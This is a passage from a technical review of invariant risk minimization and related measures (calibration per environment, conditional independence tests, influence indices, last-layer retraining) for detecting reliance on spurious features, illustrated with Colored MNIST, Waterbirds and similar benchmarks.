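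This predictor fails IRM's full definition of invariance. Among images with a score of 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment, 0.929 in the second, and 0 in an environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Checking the model's calibration in each environment would reveal these differences. The penalty does not detect them because the errors cancel. In training, the scores are slightly too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they disagree, and the two contributions to the slope add up to zero.

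The ordinary training error can't be relied on to exclude the predictor. When the penalty is zero, half the mean squared error equals $\tfrac12(1-\mathbb{E}[fy])$. This is 0.18 for $0.8d$ and $0.25-0.165b$ for the colour-dependent predictor, which is lower as long as colour matches the label more than about 71% of the time. The table compares five predictors:

| Predictor | Penalty in each training environment | Error, colour matches 80% | Error, colour matches 75% | Error, colour matches 10% |
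|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.692d + 0.246c | 0.000002 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Best invariant: 0.8d | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Counterexample: 0.625d + 0.331c | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Overconfident digit rule: d | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a very large penalty weight, IRMv1's best solution would be the counterexample, which relies on colour more than ERM's predictor does. As the weight increases from zero, the best solution moves gradually from ERM's predictor to the counterexample, so a stronger penalty makes the model less invariant.

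The digit rule $d$ uses no colour, yet its penalty is more than 20,000 times ERM's because its outputs are too confident. A large penalty therefore does not prove that a model relies on a spurious feature. ERM's penalty is tiny because the training environments are so similar. *Moment Alignment* (2025) explains that ordinary training pushes the average slope across environments towards zero, so the remaining penalty comes from how much the slope varies between environments.

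With squared error, this kind of counterexample exists only when the digit matches the label more than about 85% of the time, or about 92% with cross-entropy. In the original Colored MNIST it matches 75% of the time, which helps explain why IRM did well there. Cleaner labels can therefore make the penalty less trustworthy.

The failure was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with each method, using random settings and squared error. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in the reversed environment with the original percentages. The two did about equally well with the counterexample's percentages, although the exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. For both methods, the network that best met its training objective had about the same test error as a model that always outputs 0.

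### Noise and memorisation

So far we have assumed unlimited data. In a finite sample, the digit matches the label slightly more often in one environment than in another by chance, so even a perfectly invariant predictor gets a penalty. For $0.8d$ and 10,000 images per environment, the average penalty from this noise is about 0.00002, over ten times what ERM would have with unlimited data. Reducing the noise to the size of that ERM penalty would take roughly 130,000 images per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared slope by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches of data, which removes the upward bias but not the random variation.

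Kamath and colleagues tested how much such noise matters when training relies on the penalty. They took three environments in which the digit matches the label exactly 75% of the time and changed the rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes to the colours. A useful invariant predictor had zero penalty before the change, but afterwards only the model that always outputs 0 did. As they raised the penalty weight, IRMv1 at first behaved much as it had with the exact rates, then abruptly switched to always outputting 0.

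Large networks add another problem because they can memorise their training data. If a network outputs the correct label for every training example, then $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fy]=1$, and the penalty is zero whichever features it used. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove more generally that if the total training error is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each training environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the error curve can change. Error can't be negative, so a smooth error curve that is close to zero can't be steep.

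Calculating the penalty on new examples from the training environments would avoid the problem of memorisation, but it wouldn't expose the counterexample. Sample size matters outside Colored MNIST too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that IRM's performance depends on sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. It also cites a 2021 study in which IRM improved little on ERM in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

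### Invariant only near the training data

A model can also ignore spurious features on nearly all the training data and use them everywhere else. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved this for data with two labels in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each input contains invariant features and spurious ones, which they call environmental. Both kinds follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and the centre for the environmental features also depends on the environment. The model receives a transformation of these features that may be very complicated but loses no information, and it has unlimited data from each training environment.

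When everything is linear, whether IRM's condition rules out environmental features depends on the number of environments. If there are more environments than environmental features, then under mild assumptions any useful solution that meets the condition uses only invariant features. Otherwise, some solution that uses environmental features meets the condition and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

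Suppose a model uses two background features, grass and fencing, to tell cows from camels in two countries. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. In the first country, the grass measure has mean $y$ and the fencing measure has mean 0. In the second, the means are swapped. Both measures have independent noise of variance 1, so their sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both countries, and the best predictor based on the sum is the same in each. This predictor meets IRM's full definition, not only the weaker condition behind the penalty. But in a third country, where grass has mean $-y$ and fencing has mean 0, it is wrong 76% of the time.

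If the model can be nonlinear, a small penalty may not show invariance even with many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation using balls around the training centres that together contain almost all the training examples. The representation passes on only the invariant features inside the balls but all features outside them, and the final predictor is the one ERM would use. The penalty is tiny because so few training examples lie outside the balls.

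For example, suppose there are 100 environmental features, each with noise of variance 1, and ten training environments. There are then 20 balls, one for each label in each environment, and a training example typically lies about 10 units from the centre of its ball. If the balls have a radius of 14.1, at most about four in a million training examples fall outside them. When a new environment's centres are all at least 19.1 units from every training centre, fewer than six in a million of its examples fall inside a ball, so the model behaves like ERM on almost all of them. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, and ERM's predictor worked reasonably well in each training environment, the theorem implies that the model is wrong on at least about 97.5% of the new examples.

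This proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the example needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already argued that training may produce the deceptive model, because using the environmental features lowers its error on the few examples outside the balls. In slides on their paper, they suggest that limiting the complexity of the representation might help. The model's existence is still a problem for measurement, because a low penalty is evidence only about the kinds of input used to calculate it, and a model can treat other inputs differently.

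### Do the repairs give a better measure?

Huh and Baidya trace the failure to the way IRMv1 compares environments. It requires $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}_e[fy]$ to be equal within each environment, but both can change from one environment to the next. Their alternative, MRI, compares environments directly. It requires the average output for each label to be the same everywhere, and its practical version, MRI-v1, requires

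$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[fy]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[fy]\quad\text{for all training environments } e \text{ and } e'.$$

The counterexample fails this test because its average is 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other. $0.8d$ passes, with an average of 0.64 in both. But a model that always outputs 0 also passes, and so does the sum of grass and fencing, whose product with $y$ averages 1 in both countries. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features in linear problems, but only if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ in varied enough ways.

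Like methods that match distributions, MRI-v1 can reject the right model, because it assumes that the labels and the invariant features are distributed the same way in every environment. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the correct predictor is $X_1$, but the average of $X_1Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

MRI-v1 does seem to be a better training method than IRMv1 on some artificial data. Both were tested on a version of Colored MNIST with cleaner labels, using the more stable of two ways of enforcing the condition. In the reversed environment, MRI-v1 had a cross-entropy of 0.29 and IRMv1 had 0.47, while a reference network trained without the spurious correlation had 0.24. The accuracies were 90% for MRI-v1 and 91% for IRMv1, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference, as in the two-number example. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, two of the more realistic DomainBed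 datasets, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

Yoshida and Slavakis try to make up for a lack of varied environments by simulating more extreme ones. They take a weighted sum of the penalties from the training environments, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative, which exaggerates the differences between environments. For this to work, the penalty has to be an average over examples, so they square each example's slope before averaging instead of afterwards. A second version adds the variance of these penalties across environments.

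The new penalty is a worse measure of invariance than the old one. In the two-number example, before any extrapolation, it is 0.23 for the invariant predictor $0.8d$ but only 0.09 and 0.11 for the colour-dependent one, and it is still 0 for a model that always outputs 0. Squaring each example's slope penalises large errors whatever their cause, so even a perfect invariant predictor gets a high penalty when some labels are noisy. Strong enough extrapolation would give the invariant predictor a lower penalty than the colour-dependent one, but choosing how much to use would require already knowing which predictor was invariant.

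As a training method, extrapolation helped most in a small linear problem with similar environments, where it cut the average squared error in the weights on the invariant features from 0.80 to 0.22. On images, the variance version raised average accuracy over four datasets only from 68.2% to 69.3%, and on PACS it scored 75.9%, below ERM's 76.7%.

The same experiments show that a small value of the original penalty can be misleading. Yoshida and Slavakis recorded this penalty on Colored MNIST over the last 50 passes through the training data. It approached zero for networks trained with ordinary IRMv1. The networks trained with extrapolation kept higher penalties but had better accuracy and calibration in the test environment.

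## Can comparing environments reveal reliance on unstable features?

Comparing environments can reveal that a model relies on an unstable feature, but only if the feature's relation to the answer differs between the collected environments. A small difference can be enough. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, which is enough to distinguish a model that follows colour from one that follows the digit, without any data from the environment where the relation is reversed.

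### One curve per environment

A network for Colored MNIST gives each image a single score, and a higher score means that label 1 is more likely. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was actually 1 at each score, with a separate curve for each environment. If two curves differ, images with the same score have label 1 more often in one environment than in the other, so the predictor isn't invariant.

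We can calculate points on these curves for simple rules, assuming that half the images in each environment have label 1. Each entry below is the share of images with label 1:

| Images | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red images | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| All digits 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red, digits 5 to 9 | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Red, digits 0 to 4 | 57% | 75% | 4% |

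A colour rule gives every red image the same score, so its three curves pass through 80%, 90% and 10% at that score. The three curves for a digit rule all pass through 75%. A model that uses both features can score each combination of digit and colour differently, and its two training curves differ most where digit and colour predict different labels. The gap is 18 percentage points for red images of the digits 0 to 4, but 4 points for red images of the digits 5 to 9.

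Such a plot needs many images at each score. With 100 red images from each training environment, the 10-point gap is about twice its standard error, while with 1,000 it is about six times its standard error. A network's scores are continuous, so images with similar scores have to be grouped, and the groups at the extremes may be small. In the 2019 plot, IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, both with and without the reversed environment, but still separated at the extremes. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images there to estimate the differences and therefore to remove them in training.

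A model that uses a good feature, such as damaged blood vessels in the retina, can also have different curves at different clinics if the clinics have different shares of sick patients. One alternative is to compare the scores of images with the same label, instead of the labels of images with the same score. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this would work on Colored MNIST, where every environment has the same mix of digits and the same mix of labels. It would fail if the mix of digits changed.

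### Calibration in every environment

A plot has to become a number before anyone can rank models by it. Shalit, Yoav Wald and two colleagues proposed in 2021 to use calibration. A classifier $f$ is calibrated in every training environment if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\;E=e]=\alpha$$

for every environment $e$ and every probability $\alpha$ that the classifier gives there. All the curves then lie on the diagonal, so they coincide. Conversely, if the curves coincide somewhere else, a single relabelling of the scores moves them all onto the diagonal, and it never increases the mean squared error. For example, if patients with a score of 0.95 have a 75% chance of disease in every hospital, replacing 0.95 with 0.75 is enough.

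A classifier can be calibrated on pooled data without being calibrated in each environment. Suppose it gives some patients a 90% chance of disease, and the true share with the disease is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, the pooled share is 90%, and the classifier looks calibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all $N$ predictions:

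$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

For simple rules on Colored MNIST, the errors in percentage points are:

| Model | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rule, 75% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit rule, 95% confident | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour rule, 85% confident | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

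The colour rule is perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data, but it is 5 points overconfident in one training environment and 5 points underconfident in the other. The last row shows that calibration also needs a separate check on accuracy.

Calibration gives the right answer on the two-number version of Colored MNIST, where the IRMv1 penalty fails. Shalit and colleagues show that, among the symmetric classifiers they consider, only the digit-based one and the constant one are calibrated in both training environments. They also point out that a classifier calibrated in several environments is calibrated in any environment whose distribution is a linear combination of theirs. This includes the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, whose distribution is eight times that of the first training environment minus seven times that of the second. But calibration errors are multiplied by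 the same factors. The colour rule's errors of 5 points in opposite directions become $8\times5+7\times5=75$ points, and even errors of 1 point could become 15.

How many environments are enough in general? Shalit and colleagues answer this for linear classifiers with unlimited data. In their setting, each environment $i$ has $d$ spurious features that follow a bell curve for each label, with means $\pm\tfrac12\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. The invariant features follow the same curves everywhere. If there are more than $2d$ training environments, and

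$$\dim\operatorname{span}\left\{\begin{bmatrix}\Sigma_i v+\mu_i\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\right\}_{i}=d+1\quad\text{for every } v\neq 0,$$

then a linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them gives the spurious features no weight. The condition means that the environments differ in enough independent ways, and it fails only for exceptional sets of environments.

The reason is that a linear score's curve depends on the gap between the two labels' average scores, divided by the variance of the score. This ratio has to be the same in every environment, so each new environment adds a restriction on the weights of the spurious features. With too few environments, some nonzero weights can satisfy all the restrictions. The sum of grass and fencing from the previous section has a gap of 2 and a variance of 2 in both countries, so a classifier based on it can be perfectly calibrated in both and still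 fail in a third. The theorem requires at least five environments for two background features and at least 201 for 100 features.

Regression with $d_c$ causal features requires more than $\max(d_c+2,\,d)$ environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a similar result for linear IRM. If the model has $d$ inputs and its representation keeps $r$ dimensions, invariance across more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different training environments extends to all environments. With 10 inputs, that means more than 7 environments if the representation keeps 5 dimensions, and more than 19 if it keeps only one.

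### Ranking models by calibration

Shalit and colleagues also tested calibration as a way to choose between networks. They trained 100 networks on Colored MNIST with each of three methods (ERM, IRM and their own method, which penalises calibration errors in each environment). Average ECE on new images from the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. They suggest setting a minimum accuracy in the training environments and then picking the model with the lowest average ECE.

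This works well for that collection of networks, but average ECE mixes two faults. In the table above, the average training error is 20 points for the overconfident digit rule and 5 for the colour rule, so the colour rule would rank higher. Recalibrating both on the pooled data first would fix this, because the digit rule's error would drop to 0 while the colour rule's would stay at 5.

Better calibration can also raise accuracy in a new environment without changing which features a model uses. On CivilComments, Shalit and colleagues adjusted the scores of a model trained with ERM, using an increasing function chosen to limit the error in the worst training environment. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.0%. An increasing function can't reverse the order of any two comments, so the gain must come from moving the threshold at which the model calls a comment toxic. Their method that changes the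 network's upper layers reached only 80.4%. The correlation between calibration and accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about features than it seems. In his 2022 slides, Shalit lists as an open question whether calibration is "a red herring".

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, used the idea to compare ERM with five approximations of IRM. They argue that if a model is invariant, its calibration error should be the same in every environment, so they measured the variance of ECE across environments, including the test environment. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training at a point where the methods had similar accuracy in the test environment. The variances below are in squared percentage points:

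| Method | Average test accuracy | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 | 31.1 |
| Information-bottleneck IRM | 76.8% | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0% | 1.9 | 45.8 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| IRM-Game | 76.7% | 4.4 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Pareto IRM | 75.5% | 11.2 | 6.2 | 33.5 | 17.0 |

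IRMv1 had the highest average accuracy but the least consistent calibration, so the two measures can rank a method very differently. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that the information-bottleneck version, which also penalises the variance of the features, comes closest to IRM's aim. Its lead is not clear, though, because IRM-Game has a slightly lower average variance in calibration and Pareto IRM did best on PACS. The uncertainty in Pareto IRM's variance on PACS was larger than the variance itself. Yoshida and Naganuma also explain that the extra penalty prevents overconfidence, which could make calibration more consistent without removing any spurious feature.

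Equal calibration errors also don't imply equal calibration curves. The colour rule's error is 5 points in both training environments, so the variance between them is zero, although its curves are 10 points apart. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this problem by assuming that networks are always overconfident, but the colour rule is underconfident in the environment where colour matches 90% of the time. Including the reversed environment would expose the rule, but that requires test data that people usually lack.

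### Testing for independence

Statisticians would state the same requirement as a conditional independence: once we know the representation, the environment gives no further information about the answer. In symbols,

$$Y\perp\!\!\!\perp E\mid\Phi(X).$$

Invariant causal prediction, the 2015 method of Peters and colleagues, tests this using each subset of the input variables as $\Phi(X)$, so ten variables give 1,024 subsets to test. One version fits a regression in each environment and checks whether the leftover errors have the same distribution. In the IRM paper's example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, this check would reject even the correct variable, $X_1$, because the noise in $Y$ varies between environments. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method was conservative and left out most of the true causes as well as the false ones.

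The test is easy if a representation has only a few possible values. To test a colour rule, someone can compare the labels of red images across environments, then do the same for green ones. But a network's representation is usually a long list of continuous numbers, and no two images share exactly the same list, so the test requires an assumption about how images with similar representations are related.

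Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Call a test valid at level $\alpha$ if it raises a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds. Then for every continuous distribution $Q$ in which the independence fails,

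$$\Pr_Q(\text{the test raises an alarm})\le\alpha .$$

A test that is valid at the 5% level therefore detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, however many examples it uses. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. Shah and Peters note that the theorem also covers comparisons between two environments, where $E$ only indicates which environment an example came from. But it requires a continuous conditioning variable, so it doesn't apply to the red and green images.

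*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a comparison can fail. In it, $C$ is a random number, $C_{30}$ is its thirtieth decimal digit, and $A$ and $B$ each equal $C_{30}$ plus separate noise of variance 1. $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of about 0.89 that seems unrelated to $C$, yet they are independent once $C$ is known exactly. A network's representation could cause the same problem in a test of invariance. If the thirtieth decimal of some component recorded which country a picture came from, the representation would determine the country, so the answer would trivially be independent of the country given the representation. No realistic sample could distinguish this representation from one whose relation to the answer really differs between countries.

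Useful tests make assumptions that rule out such cases. Smoothness is a common one. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes that one variable tends to increase with the conditioning variable. This assumption may suit classifiers, since the share of images with label 1 should normally rise with the classifier's score.

Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on regression. Applied to our problem, it predicts both the answer and the environment from the representation, multiplies the two leftover errors for each example, and checks whether the products average zero:

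$$R_i=\bigl(Y_i-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y\mid\Phi_i]\bigr)\bigl(E_i-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[E\mid\Phi_i]\bigr),\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt n\;\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)} .$$

It is valid for large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, under mild further conditions.

The average can be zero even when there is a dependence, as happens on Colored MNIST. Let $E$ be 0 in the first training environment and 1 in the second, with equally many images in each. Among red images, label 1 is 10 points more common in the second environment, so the products average $+0.025$. Among green images it is 10 points less common, so they average $-0.025$. The overall average is zero, so the test would miss the colour rule. Giving red and green images opposite weights would solve this, but it requires knowing that these are the right groups.

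He et al. study the same problem with continuous variables, where the dependence changes sign as the conditioning variable increases. They compare examples only with others that have similar values of that variable, and choose how similar by maximising the test's estimated power. This can find dependences that the simple average misses, but it can also pick up patterns caused by regression errors, which leads to more false alarms. When the regressions were trained on 200 examples, some choices of similarity pushed the false alarm rate well above the intended 5%, but with 1,000 examples it stayed under control.

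They also prove that the difficulty with this family of tests lies entirely in the regressions. If the true averages were known, a valid test could detect any fixed dependence given enough data. But when the averages are estimated and the regressions stay slightly wrong as the test sample grows, their errors eventually produce a false finding of dependence almost every time. A positive result for a large network may therefore come from poor regressions, and a negative result may come from a weak test.

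The strength of the dependence is just as hard to measure. Ye, Xie and colleagues considered the conditional mutual information between environment and label given the model's prediction. In the original training environments of Colored MNIST, this is zero for a rule that predicts from the digit and about 0.014 bits for one that predicts from the colour. In a simple version of the problem, where they could calculate the quantity exactly, its correlations with worst-environment accuracy were about −0.99. When they estimated it with a published test instead, the correlations were −0.08 and −0.12.

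### How environments pull on the final layer

Ye and colleagues propose a different measure, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. It asks how a trained model's final layer would change if one environment counted slightly more in training. If the model treats all the environments alike, it shouldn't matter which one gets the extra weight. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the network into a feature extractor and a final layer with weights $\gamma$, and freeze the extractor.
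2. For each environment $e$, calculate how $\gamma$ would move per unit of extra weight on that environment's error $\ell_e$. This is the influence, $I_e=-H^{-1}\nabla_\gamma\ell_e$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective with respect to $\gamma$.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix of these movements across environments and take the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, $V=\ln\|\mathrm{Cov}_e(I_e)\|_2$.
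4. Pool the data, deal the examples out at random into the same number of artificial environments, and calculate the index again. This gives a baseline for environments that differ only by chance.

Ye and colleagues freeze the extractor because the two parts of a network can compensate for each other. A final-layer weight could grow while the extractor shrinks the same feature even more, so the model would rely on that feature less. Freezing also makes the calculation up to 2,000 times faster.

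Suppose a model has a single weight, $\gamma$, and predicts the label as $\gamma$ times the colour, where label and colour are each $+1$ or $-1$. Under half the mean squared error, the best $\gamma$ is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second, so ERM gives 0.7. Upweighting the first environment lowers $\gamma$ at a rate of 0.1, and upweighting the second raises it at the same rate. The variance of these two effects is 0.01, so $V=\ln 0.01\approx-4.6$. With 10,000 images per environment, shuffling would typically give about −11. If the model uses the digit instead, the best weight is 0.5 in both environments, so the real and shuffled values are both around −11.

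The most direct check is a simulation in which Ye and colleagues knew the true weights. They trained linear models on five environments and repeated this 500 times. The average index was 15.8 for ERM, 5.3 for IRM and 1.3 for risk extrapolation. The squared weights on the spurious features followed the same order, at 0.58, 0.11 and 0.03.

They then trained 501 networks with ERM on versions of Colored MNIST with five environments. In the first version, colour was misleading on 20% of the images in every environment, and in the last this share ranged from 0% to 40% across environments. The index correlated with the spread of these shares at 0.987, so it measures how diverse the environments are, which helps in deciding whether ERM is good enough. But a low value doesn't mean low reliance. In every version, colour is right on 80% of the pooled images and the digit on 75%, so ERM probably relied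 heavily on colour throughout, even when the index was at its baseline.

In a third experiment, Ye and colleagues trained 400 networks at each of five penalty weights, with IRM and with risk extrapolation, on two sets of training environments. All the networks had good test accuracy. The correlations between the index and worst-environment accuracy were −0.84 and −0.95 for IRM, and −0.97 and −0.98 for risk extrapolation.

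These correlations probably overstate how well the index detects reliance, because the training penalty is part of $H$. In the single-weight example, adding an IRMv1 penalty with a weight of 100 moves the nearby minimum only from 0.70 to 0.685, so the model relies on colour almost as much as before. But $H$ rises from 1 to about 176, and the index falls from −4.6 to about −15. The shuffled baseline falls by nearly the same amount, so the gap between the index and the baseline hardly changes, which makes it a safer measure than the index itself.

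Ye and colleagues used the gap in a trial on the four photo collections of VLCS. They trained four methods on three of the collections, with 12 runs each, and kept the fourth for a final check:

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar collections | Real index compared with shuffled | Accuracy in the worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.3% | Nearly the same | 62.8% |
| Mixup | 84.2% | Nearly the same | 63.9% |
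| Group DRO | 80.7% | Clearly higher | 60.2% |
| IRM | 45.1% | Excluded for low accuracy | 31.3% |

They correctly predicted from the index that Group DRO would do worse than ERM and Mixup (which trains on blends of examples). But accuracy on the familiar collections ranked all four methods the same way as the final check, so the index wasn't needed to rank them. The raw index would have been slightly misleading, since it was higher for Mixup (2.6) than for ERM (1.8). The IRMv1 penalty would have been more misleading, since it was about 46 times as large for Mixup as for ERM.

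When they held out a different collection, all three remaining methods had an index close to the baseline, and their worst accuracies were similar, from 70.6% to 72.9%. In this case the index was useful, because it correctly indicated that switching methods would bring little improvement.

An index near the baseline doesn't guarantee good accuracy in a new environment. In the first trial, ERM's average accuracy was at least 73.6% on each familiar collection but 62.8% on the fourth, unfamiliar one. Ye and colleagues recommend collecting data from more environments when the index is near the baseline, because either the model may be invariant or the environments may be too similar.

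### Features that never vary in training

Like IRM's condition, all these measures miss an unstable feature if its relationship to the label happens not to vary across the training environments. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, the colour rule's two curves would coincide, a version of the rule that predicted with 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated in both, and both environments would produce the same gradient on the final layer.

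Ye and colleagues accept this limit. They assume that any feature that is stable across the training environments is stable everywhere, and they consider it unrealistic to expect a model to avoid a feature that never varied in training.

People also can't reliably make up for missing environments by splitting the data they have. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the split was meant to reveal. For example, someone could split these Colored MNIST images by whether the digit rule gets the label right. The digit would then predict the label correctly for every image in one group and none in the other, while colour would predict it correctly for 80% of the images in both. Comparing the two groups would suggest that colour was the invariant feature and the digit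 the spurious one.

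## Does the model contain the invariant feature, use it, or both?

Networks trained in the ordinary way often contain the invariant feature but base many of their predictions on a spurious one. "The model has learned the invariant feature" can therefore mean two things. The feature may be *present*, meaning that a simple predictor can recover it from the model's representation, or the model may *use* it, meaning that changing the feature changes the prediction. Accuracy and calibration depend only on a model's outputs, so they can't show what else its representation contains.

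### Four models with two sets of scores

Consider four possible models for Colored MNIST, where colour is a better guide than the digit in training but misleading in the test. The last column gives each model's accuracy after someone fits a new final layer to images where colour matches the label half the time:

| Present in the representation | Used for the prediction | Training accuracy | Accuracy with reversed colours | Accuracy with a new final layer |
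|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | Colour | 85% | 10% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| Digit and colour | Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Digit | Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first two models give the same answer to every image, so no accuracy test can distinguish them in any environment. However, training a new final layer fixes the first model, while the second still performs at chance. The last two models also agree on every image, but one of them still contains the colour feature and could start using it after further training.

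### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this repair to real networks. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, and the rarest of the four bird-background combinations appears in 56 of the 4,795 images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer on held-out images in which all four combinations were equally common.

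They did the same for three other datasets. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, meaning the worst combination of label and spurious feature, and average accuracy weighted by how common each group is in training:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
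| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the new layer did slightly better than group DRO, which trains the whole network and scored 91.4%. So the frozen network must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds.

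Another experiment supports this without any retraining. A network trained only on birds against their matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the ordinary test images, but 94% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. However, these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned to recognise birds there.

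Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture determined the label. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on that digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the bottom picture from the networks' frozen features with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. The classifier did much worse when the picture was a car or a truck, so a simple enough spurious feature can keep a network from learning the invariant one well.

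Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer on held-out data gave a clear improvement only when those data were better balanced than the original training data. A 2023 study had found that retraining helped even when both datasets had the same imbalance. Hill and colleagues attribute those earlier gains to hidden forms of balancing, such as giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

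So the information about which feature is invariant comes from the balanced data, not from retraining, and balancing the data requires knowing the spurious feature or finding a good substitute for that knowledge. The same experiments support the claim that the networks contain the invariant feature. For a given balance in the held-out data, the retrained networks had about the same worst-group accuracy as networks trained with that balance from the start, most clearly on CivilComments.

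### What a new last layer can't remove

A last layer can only reweight and add the numbers it receives. If a representation consisted of the single number $d+c$, where $d$ is the digit and $c$ the colour, no weight could separate the digit from the colour. If the representation also contained $d-c$, the layer could add the two numbers and get $2d$.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that this kind of mixing limits retraining. Their images joined a digit, the spurious feature, to a photograph that determined the label. They replaced one half of an image at a time and measured how much of the change in output came from replacing the photograph. The photograph's share was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% after retraining the last layer, but 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative.

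They trace the problem to a common step that averages each feature over the whole image. Before that step, most locations responded almost entirely to either the photograph or the digit. Replacing the plain average with a learned weighting of locations raised the share to 95.2%, so the two features were separate in the network until the averaging mixed them.

A medical example suggests that a model can still rely somewhat on a spurious feature after a large gain in worst-group accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the Waterbirds result (worst-group accuracy of 72.9% before retraining the last layer and 92.6% after) and also tested retraining on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant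 ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

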